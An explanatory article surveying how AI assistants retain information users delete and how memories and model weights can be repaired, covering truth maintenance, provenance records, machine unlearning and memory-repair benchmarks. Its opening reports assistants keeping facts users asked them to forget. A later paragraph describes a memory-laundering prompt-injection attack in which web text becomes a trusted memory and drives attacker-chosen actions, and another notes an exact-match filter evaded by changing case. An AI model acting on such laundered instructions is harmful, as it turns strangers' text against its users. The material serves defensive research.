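*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of current products retaining information that users tried to delete. ChatGPT repeated a fact the user had just asked it to forget. Copilot used a fact the user had removed from its saved memories, because the original chat still contained it. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to those prompts remained and revealed the same information. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

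In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used invented secret codes to test whether an agent could still reveal information after the record holding it was deleted. They put a code into the agent's memory, combined the stored records into a summary, and deleted the record that held the code. When asked once for the code, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave it in about two thirds of cases. It never produced the code in matched runs where the memory had never held it. In another test, the memory held only the code's three parts, in separate records, and a rule for joining them. Three models reassembled the code in 62–99% of cases, although a search for the full code would have found nothing to delete.

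### Storing each belief with its reasons

Programs that reason from assumptions had this problem long before chatbots. When such a program gives up an assumption, it should also give up the conclusions it drew from that assumption. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the usual solution, a truth maintenance system, to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT, published in 1979. This system is a separate module that stores each belief with the reasons for it. If a reason fails, the module checks whether the belief has another. If it has none, the module marks the belief as "out", meaning no longer believed, and checks everything that relied on it.

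A later version, which de Kleer (1986) describes in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labels every belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. Suppose a network of facts contains these seven assumptions:

- A: Dolphins are fish. (A helper's mistake.)
- B: Fish have scales.
- C: Fish have gills.
- D: Animals with gills can breathe underwater.
- E: Fish live in water.
- F: Dolphins live in the sea. (From another contributor.)
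- G: Whatever lives in the sea lives in water.

The program draws four conclusions from them. When someone withdraws A, the program crosses out every set that includes A and keeps a conclusion only if at least one of its sets remains.

| Conclusion | Sets that support it | After A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins have scales | A + B | Withdrawn |
| Dolphins have gills | A + C | Withdrawn |
| Dolphins can breathe underwater | A + C + D | Withdrawn |
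| Dolphins live in water | A + E, or F + G | Kept, because of F + G |

Searching the network for "fish" would have missed all three false conclusions. A cruder program that deleted everything it had ever derived from A would have removed them, but also the true statement that dolphins live in water.

The second set of reasons has to be independent of the first, which can be hard to establish when the reasons come from people. Open Mind Commons might ask a visitor whether porpoises are fish only because a helper had said that dolphins are. If the visitor says yes, the answer looks like independent evidence, even though the program's question suggested it. To discount that answer later, the program would have to store why it asked the question.

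Truth maintenance also can't determine which assumption is false. If the network contains "Dolphins are mammals" and "No mammal is a fish", de Kleer's system can record that these two statements and A can't all be true. Somebody still has to choose which to withdraw, and a troll could choose badly, as in Walker's self-correcting version of Animal.

### What a provenance record needs to hold

A contributor's name and a date are enough to find everything one person taught directly. To find what the system built on those lessons, the record also needs a permanent identifier for every item and, for each derived entry, those of its sources. It should show which sources were needed together and which were alternatives. A list of A, E, F and G as the sources of "Dolphins live in water" would not show that F and G are sufficient. The original wording is also worth keeping. If the record lists the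 answers that used an entry, the shop can contact the customer it wrongly turned away.

Language models make the links harder to record because it is hard to tell which of the notes given to a model shaped its reply. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, assumes that all of them did. For each reply, DeLLM stores the identifiers of every message it gave the model. If the user deletes a message, DeLLM deletes each reply that had it as input, then each reply that had one of those replies as input, and so on.

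In an ordinary chat, the model receives the earlier conversation with each new question, so under this rule deleting the first message would delete everything after it. DeLLM therefore supplies at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the question. On one set of conversations, this reduced the share of correct answers from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. On a set with longer entries, both models did better than when they received the whole history, probably because their input contained less irrelevant text.

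### Where the trail breaks

Tracing most obviously fails when an error is copied elsewhere. Wikipedia's page history shows when editors removed the "Brazilian aardvark", but it has no link to the book that had already printed the name. To correct a copy, someone has to know who copied the original, and the system that copied it must have kept the original's identifier. The tree of animals that passed from a website to two universities had no identifiers.

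A summary that merges a hundred notes depends on all of them, so deleting one note makes the whole summary suspect. Ohrimenko proposes rewriting the summary from the remaining notes, which works only if the system has kept them. Merging can also hide a second contributor. If a troll and a helper teach the same true fact and the system merges their lessons under the troll's name, an operator who later removes everything from the troll will also lose the helper's lesson.

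The recorded source of a memory can also be wrong. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that read untrusted text and condense it into a memory that no longer shows where the text came from. An instruction from a stranger's web page can then look like the user's own wish. In invented test cases, memories condensed this way by the model Qwen2.5-14B led to the action the attacker wanted 93% of the time. Under the proposed remedy, the platform rather than the model keeps the source label, and the label is checked again just before the agent acts. In the tests, memories from outside sources could no longer authorise a high-risk action by themselves, but the agent could still carry out harmless actions the user had confirmed.

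Even a label that the platform keeps can mislead. If a troll takes over a helper's account, the platform will record the troll's lessons under the helper's name, and a manager who deletes everything under that name will also lose the helper's good lessons.

Some links are never recorded. *MemTX* (2026) presents a memory system with cascading repair but acknowledges that the system can't repair an unrecorded derivation. Searching for similar text finds only some of the missing links, because a false note can still influence an agent after several rewordings (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, 2026). One missing link also hides everything beyond it. If a system records 99% of its links, an entry ten steps from the original error has about a 90% chance of a complete trail (0.99¹⁰).

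For this reason, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a repair state which derived items they repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach. Reporting only that they deleted the note would not meet that standard.

### Taking a lesson out of model weights

The surest way to remove a lesson from model weights is to restore a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved before the lesson), take the lesson out of the later data, and repeat the later training. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it restored the previous version without retraining.

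The work needed to remove an error depends on how long it went unnoticed. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can, and finds an error after three weeks would have to go back about 100 updates. The data from those weeks may also be contaminated, because users' conversations contain the flawed model's replies and the users' reactions to them. A clean checkpoint retrained on those conversations could learn the same error again, even if the operator had removed the original lesson.

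Sharded training reduces the work of removing an error. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). Suppose a company has a million conversations. It divides them into ten shards of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. To answer a question, it runs all ten models and combines their answers, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the company adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice.

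If a bad conversation turns up in the fourth slice of shard seven, the company restores that shard's model to the weights it saved before the fourth slice and retrains it from there without the conversation. It doesn't touch the other nine models. If training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, this takes at most a tenth of the work of retraining all ten. The removal is exact, because the bad conversation played no part in training the new model. The design also limits the harm before the conversation is found, because a lesson in one shard can directly influence only one of the ten votes.

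A troll's lessons will rarely all be in one shard, though. Twenty bad conversations assigned at random would reach about nine of the ten shards, and *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the work of retraining several shards at once among the method's limitations. An operator could avoid much of this work by putting everything that one account teaches into the same shard, but that would not help against a troll with twenty accounts.

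The more serious drawback is that each model learns from only a tenth of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the result an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), sharding handles removal requests quickly and without loss of accuracy on simple tasks, but complex tasks need help from other methods, such as starting each model from one that has already learned something related. With a chatbot, the company would also have to run ten models for every reply, and ten paragraphs are much harder to combine by a vote than ten yes/no answers.

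In approximate unlearning, the operator instead estimates how the unwanted data influenced the weights and adjusts them to counteract it. This takes much less computation, but nobody can be sure that the adjusted model matches one that never saw the data. Ohrimenko notes that other researchers have extracted supposedly forgotten data from models after approximate unlearning. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes an approximate method, cites a 2026 conference paper, "Unlearning isn't deletion", on whether unlearning can be reversed, and another paper on how unlearning fails after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding both to one decimal place would give 0.3 and erase the change.

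*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the field was still in its early stages, with basic disagreements about how to define and test unlearning. In the experiments by Saleh and colleagues, which concerned memory rather than weights, the scoring program sometimes missed a secret that the model had revealed, because the secret was in a part of the reply that the program didn't read. An operator using a similar test would have wrongly concluded that the deletion had worked.

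How much this matters depends on why the operator wants the information gone. Much of the research on unlearning concerns private or copyrighted text, where any recoverable trace may be a failure. A company that wants its chatbot to stop giving the 14-day rule can tolerate a trace that never appears in answers to ordinary questions. But if the model keeps learning from its users, further training might bring back a lesson that unlearning only suppressed.

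### Deleting a note and its descendants

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten short statements, by asking the system to forget one statement and then asking about it. Two models that kept the whole conversation, and had instructions to honour such requests, still answered 96% and 98.5% of the questions about facts they had been told to forget. With DeLLM, both models answered 2.5% of these questions, close to the 1–2% they got right with no memory, and still answered every question about the other facts.

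Deleting messages that resemble the unwanted fact did much worse than DeLLM in a smaller test. At one setting, the model still answered 9% of questions about the facts it was meant to forget and lost 14% of the answers it should have kept. Removing as much as DeLLM did meant deleting so many messages that the model could answer only about 26% of the questions about other facts.

DeLLM follows links only from messages to the model's replies. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" but had also written "I usually run next to river Seine", the second message stays because the user wrote it without the system's help. The tests used short facts, and each request specified which message to delete. A user who has forgotten when they mentioned Paris would need the system to find the message first.

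Saleh and colleagues likewise could no longer recover the secret, in the settings they tested, after they removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted record. Their benchmark had a complete record of which summaries those were. They also tried a filter that blocked the secret from entering memory again, but it did not remove copies already there. The filter matched only exact text, so changing a capital letter to lowercase would have been enough to get past it.

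Removing derived items can discard a lot of useful work, so some systems try to rebuild them. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first takes every affected item out of use, then reconstructs what it can from sources that are still valid. It returns an item to service only if the item passes a check. On the same tasks, six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available after their source changed. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as the links between items are complete.

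After a deletion, MemoRepair restored only 22% of the items it considered for rebuilding in one set of tasks and 5% in another. After a correction, it restored 45% and 33%, respectively. The difference makes sense, because a correction, unlike a deletion, supplies a new source to rebuild from. In the shop, a manager who replaces "14 days" with "30 days" gives the assistant what it needs to rewrite the guide. If the manager only deletes the note, the assistant has no new figure to use.

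MemTX withdraws false beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding, but it doesn't undo actions taken outside the memory. If an action can be reversed, MemTX logs that it needs to be. It logs any other action as a permanent effect, which would include a refund that has already reached a customer's bank account.

### What a repair costs in good notes

An agent that has to find a bad note by itself often damages the rest of its memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious notes in 310 cases and ran each case with 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. They then asked the agent to repair its memory without telling it which note was bad. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the planted note in 86.3% of the cases where it had been stored, but they both did this and kept every legitimate note they should have kept in only 56.1% of those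 cases.

Results vary widely around the averages. With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, the agent program OpenClaw repaired 93% of cases without losing a required note, while another program, Hermes, did so in 24%. An operator therefore can't choose a memory system based on its repair score with a different agent.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, made the task easier by telling the repair program which notes were faulty. Their method follows the links from those notes, keeps claims that have other support, and repeats only the steps that the final answer needs. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 invented shopping, travel and customer-support cases. A repair could produce the right answer once and then fail when the agent received the same request again, so the third column shows the reported success rate multiplied by the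 share of successes that lasted.

| Repair method | Right answer after repair | Right both times | Legitimate notes kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every note the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, repeat only necessary steps | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
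| Follow the links, repeat nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

The targeted method looks best after one answer but does worse than the language model's judgement on the second. Repeating nearly every step gives the most lasting repair but takes about four times as many model calls. An operator might pay for those calls to repair one important account, but would probably hesitate to do so for a million.

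These results provide little evidence about derived notes, even though the paper emphasizes them. The method classified 141 of the 143 derived notes it considered as independently supported, and it set none of them aside. The check for support is also lenient. If a plan fixes both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan.

Keeping a withdrawn note as history can be better than deleting or rewriting it. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the assistant should stop recommending restaurants in Sydney but still know that the user used to live there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to such notes and mark them as outdated instead of removing them. Their system answered all 100 test questions about the past correctly, while a method that rewrote old notes in place answered 42% correctly. The system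 also follows links from an outdated note to the notes that depend on it, but the benefit of this step is less certain. Without it, the system made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each case had only six old notes, so the model nearly always received the new fact anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, whereas a real assistant would have to work them out.

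Scanning a memory for suspicious notes may be a poor substitute for tracking their provenance. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of this with PurgeBench, which plants 30 bad notes in a memory and scores a repair from 0 to 1. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score 0. A set of detectors that looked for injected commands and leaked secrets scored 0.036 because the planted notes were plausible statements. Records of origin were the most effective means of recovery in the test, though PurgeBench's developers built it alongside their own format for storing such records.

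Restoring an earlier copy of the memory doesn't require anyone to trace links, but it loses every good note added since that copy. It can also cause new errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may repeat actions it no longer remembers taking, such as sending a payment. The operator should keep the log of outside actions separate from the memory, so that restoring the memory doesn't erase the log.

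### Methods in long use and methods from the laboratory

| Method | Where the lesson is | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting an entry | Shared record | That entry | Derived entries and outside copies | Someone has to find the error | Long use |
| Truth maintenance | Shared record of formal statements | The premise and conclusions with no other support | Conclusions without recorded reasons, and copies | Recording every reason | Long use in reasoning programs, not in public records |
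| Restoring an earlier version | Any of them | Everything learned since | Outside copies and actions | All later learning | Long use |
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | Model weights | The identified lessons | The same error in later data | Repeating the later training | Exact for the data removed |
| Sharded retraining | Weights of several models | The identified lessons | The same error in later data | Weaker models, and several to run | Mostly laboratory tests on simple tasks |
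| Approximate unlearning | Model weights | Some or all of a lesson's influence | Information that may come back | Low, but the result is uncertain | Laboratory tests, with known failures |
| Deleting a note and its descendants | Long-term memory | The note and everything linked to it | Unrecorded descendants, and actions | Useful derived notes | Small laboratory tests from 2026 |

Wikipedia editors have reverted entries for more than two decades, and restoring a saved version is routine for databases and ordinary software. Both methods work without anyone knowing why an error happened. Truth maintenance also has a long history, including de Kleer's work on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. But those programs draw conclusions by explicit rules, so they can record the exact reasons for each one. A language model summarising a conversation doesn't provide such reasons.

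The newer methods for assistants' memories have been tried for a much shorter time. Their developers tested them on at most a few hundred invented cases or on existing sets of tasks, often with complete provenance records, and did not follow a public service for months to see whether repaired errors returned. Such repair is also still rare in research, with only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offering any form of rollback. An operator who may want to use these methods later should start storing the provenance links now, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them after the assistant has summarised its notes and deleted the originals.
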